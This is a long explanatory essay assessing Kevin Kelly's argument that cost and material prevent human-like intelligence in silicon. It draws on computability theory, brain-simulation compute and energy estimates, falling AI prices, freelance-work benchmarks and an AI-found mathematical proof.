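# Kevin Kelly's argument that cost and material stand in the way of human-like intelligence in silicon

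## What Kelly argued, and what the argument assumes

Kevin Kelly is an American technology writer, the founding editor of *Wired* and a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation. *Wired* published his essay *The AI Cargo Cult*, better known by its subtitle, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on April 25, 2017. The essay disputes five assumptions behind the expectation that machines will soon outthink people and take over. Four concern whether intelligence has a single scale, how general it is, whether it has limits and how much it can achieve by itself. The other is "We can make human intelligence in silicon." Kelly replies that cost will constrain any emulation of human thinking in another medium.

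Emulation here means reproducing a system's internal steps on another system, not only its results. Kelly disputes an argument common among people who expect to run human minds on computers. They reason that a brain computes and that any computer can in principle do what any other computer does, so the substrate (the physical material a computation runs on, such as silicon chips or living neurons) should make no difference. Kelly thinks they have misread the theory behind the second claim.

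### Universal computation

A machine is capable of universal computation if it can carry out any computation another machine can, given enough time and memory. The idea dates from 1936, when the logicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently tried to define what a person can calculate by following rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) describes such a procedure, called an "effective method", as a finite list of exact instructions that yields the result in a finite number of steps. A person could in principle follow it with pencil and paper, without any insight, as in long division. Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, and the Church-Turing thesis is the claim that such a machine can carry out every effective method. He also showed that a single machine can do the work of any other by storing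 a description of that machine on its own tape and following it instruction by instruction, which is the plan ordinary computers are built on.

Kelly makes two errors in describing the Church-Turing thesis, though neither damages his argument. He dates it to 1950 instead of 1936, having written 1937 in an earlier essay on computation and physics, *God Is the Machine* (2002). He also words it as the claim that all computation above "a certain threshold" is equivalent, which sounds more like the physicist Stephen Wolfram than like Church and Turing. In *Computation and the Future of the Human Condition*, Wolfram holds that past a very low threshold all programs do computations of equal sophistication.

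The Church-Turing thesis of 1936 is about people calculating by rote, not about brains. Whether a Turing machine can simulate a brain is a separate, empirical question, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against treating the thesis as an answer to it. Kelly does not raise this objection. He grants that all thinking is equivalent "if you ignore time", which concedes more to his opponents than Church and Turing did, and he rests his case on time, memory and money.

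Kelly is right about time, since the Church-Turing thesis does not cover speed. Turing knew this, and wrote in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that, "considerations of speed apart", one digital computer with enough storage can do the work of all the others. His example was the Analytical Engine, a computer of wheels and cards that Charles Babbage planned in the nineteenth century and never finished. Turing considered it equivalent to the electronic machine then running at Manchester, though about a hundred times slower. The difference in material greatly affected speed but not what the machines could compute.

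### The argument in six steps

Kelly's third point takes up only a few paragraphs. In order, its steps are these:

1. All computation is equivalent only if one ignores time and memory, and no real computer has unlimited amounts of either.
2. In real time, meaning as fast as the original system runs, two computing systems on vastly different platforms are not equivalent.
3. So the only way to get equivalent modes of thinking is to run them on equivalent substrates.
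4. So the only way to get a very human-like thought process is to run it on very human-like wet tissue.
5. Such wetware (computing hardware made of living cells) costs a huge amount, and the closer it comes to brain tissue, the more sense it makes just to make a human, which takes nine months.
6. People also think with their bodies, including the nervous system of the gut, so an intelligence with a very different body would think differently.

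Kelly expects large AI systems on "dry silicon" to have complex and unhuman minds. He welcomes this because he considers thinking differently from people to be AI's chief asset. He compares this to flight, where inventors took their inspiration from flapping wings but ended up with propellers bolted to a fixed wing, a way of flying unknown in nature.

He does not hold all six steps with the same firmness. He introduces the one about wet tissue as an extension of the argument, and that grown neurons would think more like people is, in his words, "my prediction". The fuller text on his own site, The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, ends with the admission that he could be wrong. (The nine months are also a little generous. They produce a newborn, and an educated adult takes some twenty years more.)

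Kelly also weakens his claim about substrates right after making it. He writes that equivalent substrates are the only way to get equivalent thinking, then adds that the physical matter "greatly influences" what kind of cognition can run well in real time. The weaker claim is hard to deny, but his argument depends on the stronger one, because even if matter greatly influences cognition, a silicon brain could still work and just be expensive.

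### Real time on a different machine

As written, the argument fails at the step from the claim about real time to the claim about substrates. Suppose a host machine spends *k* steps, the overhead, on each step of the system it emulates. If the original takes *R* steps per second, the host must take at least *k* × *R* steps per second to keep up, so even an inefficient emulation can run in real time on a fast enough host. Turing allowed for this when he asked whether a digital computer could pass for a person after "suitably increasing its speed of action" and giving it adequate storage and a suitable program.

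The Atari 2600, a games console from the 1970s, makes a convenient example. Its processor runs at 1.19 million clock cycles per second and it draws 60 frames per second. Defazio and Graepel (2014), in *A Comparison of Learning Algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment*, ran a software emulator of the console on a 3.6 GHz machine (3.6 billion cycles per second) and got around 7,200 frames per second. Counting clock cycles as steps, the overhead follows:

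- The host spends 3.6 billion ÷ 7,200 = 500,000 cycles on each frame.
- The console spends 1.19 million ÷ 60 ≈ 19,800 cycles on each frame.
- So *k* ≈ 500,000 ÷ 19,800 ≈ 25.
- Real time therefore takes 25 × 1.19 million ≈ 30 million host cycles per second.

The host computer runs 120 times as many cycles per second as the console. Emulation takes 25 host cycles for each console cycle, but the game would still run far too fast to play if the software didn't slow it down. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) reports that research software built on the same emulator runs at 60 frames per second in real-time mode and up to 6,000 at full speed. The host doesn't need an infinite tape either. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on machine learning in games, gives the console's working memory as 128 bytes, and the host needs room only for that, the game and the emulator.

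Kelly knew of cases like this. In 2002 he wrote that Dell computers were running Amigas, a home computer of the 1980s, and that the Amigas could in turn run Commodores.

Kelly could fairly reply that consoles and PCs are both silicon, so this evidence doesn't show how large *k* would be for living tissue. But he moves from "vastly different platforms" in general to a need for equivalent substrates, and the condition for keeping up has no term for the material. Turing's two machines, the Manchester computer and Babbage's Engine, did differ in material. If the Manchester computer was a hundred times faster, it could have spent about a hundred steps on each of the Engine's and kept pace. The remaining question is how large *k* would be for living tissue.

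### How large the overhead can be

The extended Church-Turing thesis does concern speed. It is the hypothesis that reasonable classical machines can simulate one another with at most polynomial overhead, meaning that if one machine needs *T* steps, another needs no more than about *T* raised to some fixed power. This rules out exponential slowdowns, in which each added step on the original machine could double the work of the machine simulating it. The hypothesis is empirical, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a continuing debate over whether quantum computers refute it. Kelly doesn't appeal to quantum effects in the brain, so this possible exception doesn't support his argument.

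The thesis does not help his opponents much either. It limits how fast the overhead grows with the size of the problem, but the actual size of the overhead depends on engineering. An overhead factor of 25 satisfies the thesis, and so does a factor of a trillion. Even squaring the number of steps is allowed. If one second of the original computation takes a billion steps, the simulation could then take a billion billion, or about 32 years on a host that runs a billion steps per second.

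The overhead of emulating even a single console varies with the level of detail. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the methods of brain research on the Atari's processor, which engineers fully understand. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors and the voltage on every wire. Their optimized program ran 1,000 clock cycles per second, about 1,200 times slower than the real chip, so ten seconds of play would take over three hours. If their computer also ran at 3.6 GHz, it used 3.6 million host cycles per console cycle, compared with 25 for the ordinary emulator. Some of that gap may be due to programming, but most of it comes from the extra detail.

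mGBA's *Emulation Accuracy* (2017), an article by the developer of an emulator for handheld consoles, explains one reason why closer copying costs speed. In the hardware, several parts act during the same clock cycle. Software has to switch between them, and if it follows the timing exactly it must also stop operations halfway and store them for later. A brain would make this worse in one respect and easier in another. As Jonas and Kording point out, nervous systems work far more slowly than even this old processor, but with much more going on in parallel than in a modern one. The host has an enormous number of things to update, and a comparatively long time for each round of updates.

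Kelly also remarks that a simulation can run faster than its subject only by leaving something out, and that reality runs faster than any complete simulation of it. The console emulator fits the first point well, since it leaves out every transistor and the games still play as they should. For a brain, then, it matters a great deal what an emulation can leave out without changing the thinking. A complete simulation would be necessary only if every detail of the brain mattered to thought.

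Let *p* be the price of one step per second of computing capacity. Keeping up with a brain then costs about *k* × *R* × *p*, where both *k* and *R* depend on the level of detail. Kelly would need to show that this is more than anyone would pay, even at the coarsest level of detail that still preserves human thought, and that it will remain so as computing gets cheaper. Including the body, as he wants, raises the cost without changing the form of the calculation. His essay gives no figure for *k*, *R* or *p*, and published estimates of the brain's computation differ by many orders of magnitude.

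### Human-level and human-like

"Human intelligence in silicon" can mean a human-level system, which does tasks as well as people do by whatever process, or a human-like one, which works through processes similar to those of human thought. Turing raised this difference in 1950 as a possible objection to his test, the imitation game, in which an interrogator puts typed questions to a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. The objection was that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. Turing called this objection very strong, but wrote that it need not trouble anyone if a machine can play the game satisfactorily.

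The Atari games are a small example of this. *Learning to Play* reports that a neural network outdid human-level play in 29 of 49 games, but that comparison covers only scores, not how the network reached them. Defazio and Graepel, who trained simpler programs on the same console, gave them 5,000 rounds of a game to learn from, far more than a person needs. They also advised against letting a program act 60 times a second, because the play becomes inhumanly jittery.

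Emulator programmers make a related choice when copying a console step by step would take too much computing power. In high-level emulation, they replace a component of the console with new code that has the same visible effect but does not follow the original's steps. The mGBA project describes this as practically required for modern systems. This could give Kelly's argument some support, because step-by-step copying does become impractical, but the games still run without it.

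All six of his steps are about human-like thought and set no limit on what silicon can do by other means. Kelly himself writes that artificial minds already exceed people in certain dimensions. To count against superhuman AI, his third point needs the further premise that a machine must think like a person to match one.

Kelly makes two claims that need different evidence. The cost claim is that emulating a human brain in silicon, at the speed of a living one, costs more than anyone will pay. Whether this is true depends on the values of *k*, *R* and *p*. The likeness claim is that only brain-like living tissue will produce very human-like thought. Kelly infers the likeness claim from the cost claim, but a silicon system might come to think in human ways without emulating a brain, and then the likeness claim would be false however expensive emulation was.

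## What it would cost to copy a brain's workings in silicon

Kelly expected cost to limit any copy of human thought in another material, but he did not explain why the cost would stay high. Two philosophers have since offered energy use as a reason. A human brain runs on about 17 watts, less than an old-fashioned light bulb, and both philosophers doubt that silicon could do the same work at an affordable price.

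In *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*, Paul Thagard (2021) argues that real-world information processing depends on energy, and energy depends on the material substrate, so information processing depends on the substrate too. He concludes that thinking cannot run on just any material. He calls this argument a sketch and admits that it is not strictly deductive, because A might depend on B, and B on C, without A depending on C. To fill the gap, he takes "A depends on B" to mean that changes in B cause important changes in A.

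On that reading, the conclusion is true but modest. A different material changes how much energy the processing takes, perhaps enormously, but someone could still be able to supply it. Thagard says only that substrate independence fails in important real cases. He cites an estimate by Eliasmith and Stewart that running a brain-sized neural network on ordinary computers would take half a gigawatt, which is a great deal of power for one brain but roughly what a nuclear power plant can supply.

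### Chirimuuta's argument from evolution

Mazviita Chirimuuta (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, makes a more careful case. She calls a system practically medium independent if it meets two conditions:

1. Some formal description of the system can feasibly run in a fundamentally different material.
2. That description is rich enough to account for everything that observers have found the system able to do.

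Chirimuuta uses "fundamentally different" to mean a gap like the one between silicon and living cells. "Feasible" means possible with the resources people can reasonably expect to have, excluding speculative technology. A laptop passes because engineers could build a machine from other components that did the same jobs, though less efficiently. A system that fails is practically medium dependent. Chirimuuta thinks the brain fails because no description of it meets both conditions. Artificial neural networks run on silicon, but they leave out the brain's chemistry and reproduce only some of its abilities. A description that tracked every molecule might account for all of them, but no computer could run it.

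There could still be a description in between, but Chirimuuta argues against one on evolutionary grounds. Neurons use a lot of energy, which an animal has to get from food, and signalling takes the least energy when it exploits whatever the material already does. Her example is a forearm. If only two positions count, the arm carries one bit. If an observer can tell 16 angles apart, it carries four bits, but the signal is easier to misread and the code is harder to transfer to an object that doesn't bend like an arm. Chirimuuta reasons that if the brain's fine material details made no difference to thinking, they would be going to waste, and so much waste would not have survived evolution. So the brain probably uses them, and a silicon copy would have to imitate them at great expense.

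The philosopher Rosa Cao's *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022) describes how much a copy of the brain would have to imitate. One of its examples, quoted in the online essay *Is the mind a program?*, is ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. ATP also carries signals. It spreads waves of calcium through astrocytes, which are brain cells but not neurons, and these waves affect neurons' activity. Outside the cells, it breaks down into adenosine, which inhibits firing and seems to be a main cause of sleepiness. Inside neurons, it is a source of cyclic AMP, a messenger that can alter a neuron's response to the next stimulus within a second. A simulation that treats ATP only as fuel could therefore get the firing wrong. Chirimuuta, following Cao, adds that each neuron has many chemical sensors, and she sees no efficient way to reproduce them except with the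 original chemistry.

### Replies to the energy argument

Zoe Drayson replied to this kind of evidence in *Defending the medium-independence of computation* (2025). According to Chirimuuta, Drayson accepts that the physical properties of neural tissue affect how it processes information, but argues that to compute is to implement a formal system, and that formal systems aren't tied to any material. Chirimuuta answers that this is little help if the alternative would take a data centre the size of Asia. Chirimuuta is right about cost, since Drayson defends an equivalence in principle, which Kelly had already granted.

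A bigger problem with the evolutionary argument is that it concerns the energy available to animals. Chirimuuta's first footnote quotes a comparison that puts a large computing cluster's 2 megawatts at up to six orders of magnitude more than the brain's 17 watts. The ratio is about 118,000, or five orders of magnitude. A method of thinking 100,000 times less efficient than the brain's would have starved any animal, but it could run on that cluster's power supply. Chirimuuta defines feasibility in terms of human resources, so the fact that a method needs more energy than an animal can get does not show that it is infeasible for people.

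A copy also doesn't have to simulate all of a brain's chemistry. If adenosine mostly makes the neurons in a region less ready to fire, one slowly changing variable might stand in for a vast number of molecules. Commenters on *Is the mind a program?* raised similar objections, suggesting that leaving out ATP might only remove a source of error, or that a little extra code might replace what it does. The essay's author replied that so many mechanisms could matter that some probably do, and that each one brings in further details to simulate. That is plausible, but it leaves open how much simulating those details would cost.

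Chirimuuta accepts that neuroscientists disagree about how much detail a model can leave out. In a footnote she cites Arkhipov and colleagues (2018), who found that an extremely simplified model of cortex did surprisingly well against a more detailed one. They modelled only one layer of the visual cortex, so the result is little evidence about learning or memory. A later model of the mouse visual cortex, with about 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 simple ones, gives similar evidence. Other researchers found that its pattern of electrical currents didn't match recordings from real mice, but they improved the match by adjusting the strength of connections and adding feedback between areas, without adding any chemistry (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*).

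Chirimuuta's argument most needs an estimate of the resources a silicon copy would require, and she admits that it is missing. She suggests that someone work out how much computation it would take to simulate both the chemical and the electrical signalling in one neural circuit. The answer would show whether the obstacle is today's energy supply or something on a cosmic scale.

### How much computation a brain does

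The best-known attempt at a number leaves most of the chemistry out. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how fast a computer would have to be to perform tasks as well as a brain. He wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, and consulted more than 30 experts, including Cao. His unit was FLOP/s, floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) per second, and he considered four methods:

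- Model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to match its performance, and count the operations. This gave 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.
- Take a part of the brain that software can already approximate, such as the retina, and scale up to the whole.
- Use the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to put a ceiling on its computing.
- Infer its capacity from how much information its parts send one another, a method he discusses only briefly.

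Carlsmith gives most weight to counting mechanisms, and a rough calculation shows how this produces an estimate. A human brain has 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. If a signal crosses each one about once a second, and a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to work out its effect, the total is 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Carlsmith argues that the brain's other kinds of signalling would not add much, but Cao and Chirimuuta dispute this.

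The ceiling comes from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so 17 watts would allow at most 6 × 10²¹ erasures per second. Carlsmith thinks matching the brain is unlikely to take more FLOP/s than such a limit allows, though he doesn't think the method guarantees this. It certainly doesn't for an emulation, because a computer may need a great many operations to calculate the outcome of a chemical reaction that happens on its own in the brain.

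Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (a million billion) is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10²¹. He warns that he isn't a neuroscientist and that his choice of experts may have favoured low numbers. He also assumes ample memory, fast connections and the right software, which may be very hard to create.

His figure is for human-level performance, and human-like thought could require more. Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements for emulation "radically uncertain" and cite a 2008 estimate of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s, depending on how much biological detail the copy needs.

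### The largest simulations so far

Researchers have simulated networks with as many neurons as a human brain, though much more slowly than real time. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) describes a run on 14,012 graphics processors, the chips that also run most AI. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) reports an older run on IBM's Blue Gene/Q supercomputer. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a simulation, on Japan's K computer, of the human cerebellum, which holds most of the brain's neurons.

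The most detailed large simulation is of a mouse's cortex. A team ran it on the supercomputer Fugaku, and the University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Tokyo announced it in November 2025. It divides each neuron into a branching tree of compartments that affect one another, according to the blog post *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025). The human-scale simulations instead treat each neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs and fires.

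| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Each neuron is | Times slower than real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-scale network, Blue Gene/Q | 65 billion | 16 trillion | a point | 388 |
| Human cerebellum, K computer | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | a point | 578 |
| Whole human brain, 14,012 processors | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | a point | 65 to 119 |
| Mouse cortex, Fugaku | almost 10 million | 26 billion | a tree of compartments | 32 |

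None of these emulates anyone's brain. Nobody has a map of all the synapses in a human brain, so the whole-brain team inferred the connections from scans that divide the brain into three-millimetre cubes. They also included fewer than half as many synapses as the lowest estimate for a real brain. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on both the mouse simulation and the 2025 report, told GeekWire that simulations on the scale of a monkey brain are now within reach, but making them biologically realistic would take much more data and modelling.

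Fugaku draws roughly 30 megawatts at full load. If the mouse simulation used the whole machine, each simulated second took 32 seconds to compute and used about 270 kilowatt-hours, enough to run a human brain for almost two years.

Buying more chips would not necessarily make a brain simulation run in real time. Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory and the links between chips as the main bottlenecks in simulating brains the size of a mammal's. Peak computing speed has tripled about every two years, while the speed of the links has grown only 1.4 times over the same interval. At those rates, a simulation that runs 65 times slower than real time would take about 8 years to catch up if arithmetic were the limit and about 25 if the links were. Better software could shorten this. Most simulations update every neuron and synapse about 10,000 times per simulated second, even when nothing is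 happening. Updating the synapses only when a signal arrives could cut the computation by a few orders of magnitude, though the saving shrinks when many neurons fire at once.

### The price per hour

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, is a convenient unit for comparison. Zanichelli and colleagues note that a cluster of 100,000 has a theoretical speed of over 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which works out to about 10¹⁵ per chip. This is also Carlsmith's central estimate for a whole brain. The chip draws about 700 watts and rents for roughly $3 an hour.

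At the central estimate, a brain's computation costs $3 an hour, less than the American minimum wage. The chip uses about 41 times as much power as a brain, but its electricity costs only 7 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Carlsmith's figure is already a count of the computer's operations, so it represents the whole product *k* × *R*. If human-like thought needed a million times more computation, it would cost $3 million an hour.

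Existing simulations give two more estimates. The K computer, with a peak speed of 1.13 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, simulated the cerebellum 578 times slower than real time, so running it in real time would take about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on similar hardware. The mouse model ran 32 times slower than real time on Fugaku, whose speed Carlsmith gives as 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A human brain's 100 trillion synapses are about 3,800 times as many as that model had, so simulating the brain in similar detail and in real time would take about 5 × 10²² FLOP/s. Both estimates are crude because they assume that larger machines would work as efficiently and that an H100's operations are equivalent to a supercomputer's more precise ones.

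| Basis | FLOP/s | H100 chips | Rent per hour | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's central estimate | 10¹⁵ | 1 | $3 | 700 watts |
| Point neurons, from the K computer run | 6.5 × 10¹⁸ | 6,500 | about $20,000 | 4.6 megawatts |
| Central estimate times a million | 10²¹ | 1 million | $3 million | 700 megawatts |
| Neurons with compartments, from the Fugaku run | 5 × 10²² | 50 million | $150 million | 35 gigawatts |

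The $3 figure is too low for a copy, because one chip could not hold it. The whole-brain simulation had 16 gigabytes of memory on each of its 14,012 processors, which works out at 4.7 bytes per synapse. At that rate, 100 trillion synapses need 470 terabytes, or about 5,900 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. That count is close to the 6,500 chips in the table, so about $20,000 an hour is a better guess for a brain of point neurons, if the links between chips are fast enough.

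A large company could pay that, and a cluster of 100,000 H100s has many times the capacity. For a simulation this simple, Kelly's claim that copying a brain costs more than anyone will pay looks wrong, though he would be right that hiring a person is cheaper. Simulating neurons with compartments would cost far too much with present methods. At 10³⁰ FLOP/s, the top of the range from 2008, the chips would draw about four times as much power as the Earth receives in sunlight, and Chirimuuta's word "unfeasible" would be too weak. Whether Kelly is right about cost therefore depends mostly on how much detail human thought requires, which nobody knows. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that even their more detailed scenario, with five compartments per neuron, omits chemical modulation and long-term changes in synapses, so the resulting brain could not form new memories. Adding long-term memory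 would raise the cost, though it would not necessarily require simulating every molecule.

A brain also has to be mapped before it can be copied, which is expensive. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust report that put the cost for a mouse brain at $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for people to correct the computer's tracing of the neurons. A newer AI system reportedly makes the correcting 84 times faster. If that held for a whole mouse brain, correction would cost between $83 million and $250 million. A human brain is more than a thousand times larger, and imaging one within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes at present speeds. The map would show how the neurons connect, but researchers would still have to infer how each one behaves. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* calls human brain emulation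 "a matter of when, not if", but likely a few decades away. Mapping is a one-off cost, though, and anyone with a working model could run more copies for the price of the chips and electricity.

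## Reaching human-level results without copying the brain

Two replies to Kelly in 2017 accepted much of what he wrote about cost but denied that it mattered. Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* for the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. He called Kelly's five points, including the one about cost, "all fine", but noted that superintelligence could still exist if all five were true, because a machine doesn't have to be human-like to outperform people. Felten expected machines to overtake people gradually, in one skill after another. He compared this to baseball, which takes many skills, but where a professional is still simply better than him because the professional beats him at running, throwing and hitting.

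Kaura (a commenter's name for the blogger) addressed emulation more directly in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*. Kaura accepted that people may do human reasoning more efficiently than silicon ever could, and that copying a brain with all its noise and redundancy would probably be inefficient. But Kaura argued that this inefficiency might be surmountable, since a copy needn't be perfect at the lowest level, and that a powerful AI needn't reason like a person. Engineers can design for problem-solving alone, whereas evolution selected brains for survival and reproduction, under limits such as the energy an animal can use and the width of the birth canal. Kaura therefore expected faster hardware to help, but better algorithms to help by orders of magnitude more.

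Neither writer estimated what the alternative would cost. One of Kaura's commenters also doubted that algorithms could improve so much, because mathematicians have proved limits on some of them. For example, sorting *N* items by comparing them takes at least about *N* log *N* steps, and a fixed amount of noisy data limits how much anyone can learn from it. These limits apply to brains too, so they would support Kelly's argument only if brains were already close to them and silicon systems were stuck far away.

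### Cheaper chips and better algorithms

Cheaper chips lower *p*, the price in the formula *k* × *R* × *p*, which reduces the cost of all computing, including emulation. Better algorithms get the same result from less computation, but they can help an emulation only to a limited extent because it has to reproduce the brain's own steps. A system that only has to get the right answer can skip those steps.

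Chips alone improve fairly slowly. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips grows by about 30% a year, and the computation per unit of energy by about 40%. At 30% a year, the cost of simulating a brain of point neurons would take about 26 years to fall from $20,000 an hour to $22, a typical freelancer's rate. For neurons with compartments, the fall from $150 million an hour would take about 60 years. The main bottlenecks in brain simulation, though, are memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's measure of total capacity for running AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) includes both. According to its *Our latest work*, that capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity. Both figures include growth in the number of chips, so neither is a fall in price.

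Algorithms seem to have improved faster. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly, using 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI. Most models never take the same tests, so the researchers first put all of them on one scale:

score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and a much more capable one scores close to 100%. A computer program finds the values of *C*, *D* and α that best fit all the scores.

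The next step was to separate better algorithms from bigger training runs. Ho and colleagues assumed that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute, the total number of operations used to train the model:

*C* = *k*′ × ln(training compute) + *b*

They estimated *k*′ (not the overhead *k*) from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family have the same training recipe, so differences between them should come mostly from the amount of compute. The average *k*′ was 0.168. Among leading models, the remaining term *b*, which stands for the quality of the algorithms, rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives about 6, so each year, training a model of a given capability took roughly a sixth as much compute as the year before.

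That figure is very uncertain. Estimates range from no reduction to a 50-fold one, depending on the family of models, and the method assumes that algorithms help equally at every scale. It also counts data as part of the algorithms, because a training recipe includes both. Ho and colleagues estimate that with training compute held fixed, capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year. The most capable models gained about 0.55 a year, so on these numbers better algorithms account for roughly half of the progress, as Kaura would have expected. However, Kelly's argument is about the cost of running a model, and these estimates only cover making one.

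### The price of a given score

Epoch AI has also measured running costs. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises a study of the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

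Roodman and Bye describe this fall in AI prices as six times faster than the fall in the price of computing. They compare logarithmic rates, so a 13-fold fall each year for AI corresponds to about a 1.5-fold fall for computing. As TechSpot notes in *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), the computing data end in 2001. AI prices also fall unevenly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, costs barely moved between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

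A lower price can come from thinner profit margins as well as better technology. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this effect. They calculated the price of running a model on a benchmark by multiplying the tokens it used (pieces of text, each about three-quarters of a word) by the price per token at the time. Among the best-value models, the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. They then looked only at open-weight models, which any company can download and run, so competition should keep prices close to the cost of the hardware. After they also removed the effect of better hardware, the price still fell about 3-fold a year, which they attributed to better algorithms.

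Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, got a much smaller figure by building the kind of price index that government statisticians use. Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices and estimated that, across the market, the price per token for models of the same capability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, but did not fall at all in the last seven months.

| Estimate | What it follows | Period | Fall per year |
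|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a given score | 2023 to 2026 | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of a given score, best-value models | 2024 to 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, algorithms only | The same for open-weight models, without hardware gains | 2024 to 2025 | about 3-fold |
| Zhu | Price per token at a given capability, whole market | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |

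These results don't necessarily conflict. A buyer who needs a fixed standard of work can switch to the cheapest model that meets it, and Roodman and Bye track the price that buyer pays. Zhu's index includes all the available models, many of them poor value, and leaves out savings from models that need fewer tokens. Zhu also tried to measure prices per completed task but could not establish that they had fallen. The data covered too few of the cheapest models to test Epoch AI's result.

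The 13-fold figure is more relevant to Kelly's argument, which concerns the cost of the cheapest adequate machine. However, answering science exam questions is different from doing a job. An exam question comes with everything needed to answer it, and someone else has already decided what counts as correct.

### Paid work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to ordinary work. It collects 240 projects that people had completed for pay or as commissioned work, mostly through the freelance platform Upwork. The projects include architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Each has a written brief, the files needed for the job and a professional's finished work. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $633, or about $22 an hour.

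An AI agent gets the brief and the files and must produce the finished work. Three people then compare the agent's work with the professional's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The first results, from October 2025, supported Kelly's view. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects and would have earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Agents handed in corrupted files, floor plans that didn't match the client's sketches and, in one case, an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one.

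In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got about 21%. So the best score rose more than 16-fold in 13 months, on projects that the agents could not have looked up online. Nearly 59% of the projects were still not done to a professional's standard. This figure somewhat overstates the gap with people, since the comparison is with work that the researchers had already checked and accepted, and a second freelancer given the same brief would sometimes fail too. But Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve teamwork or talking to the client, which might be harder for AI.

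Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens it reads and $40 per million it writes. The price of an average project, $633, would therefore pay for almost 16 million written tokens, or about 12 million words. Failed attempts also cost money, so if 41.3% of attempts succeed, the agent has to write fewer than about 6.5 million tokens per attempt to be cheaper than the freelancers. The limit is lower once the buyer also pays for the tokens the agent reads and for someone to check the work, which took the evaluators 11.4 minutes on average. It would be lower again if the agent succeeds mainly on the cheaper projects.

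Speed is less of a problem. Kelly wrote that systems on very different platforms are not equivalent in real time, but a customer who only wants the result doesn't need the machine to match the brain's speed, and can pay for more speed. Anthropic, for example, sells a fast mode that writes up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price.

### A proof in mathematics

Mathematics gives an even clearer example of a result that doesn't depend on how the machine thinks. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991. The conjecture limits how much waves can concentrate when one averages over time as well as space. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

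The proof also settles two other central problems of analysis in every dimension, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture. The Kakeya conjecture concerns how little room a needle needs to turn so that it points in every direction. Human mathematicians had settled its three-dimensional case only in 2025.

The models found the proof on October 18, and a version in Lean was ready the next day. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks that each step of a proof follows from the ones before. A proof that passes is correct regardless of how a person or machine found it. The models met Felten's condition, that a machine only has to outperform people, on at least one problem that human specialists had worked on for 35 years.

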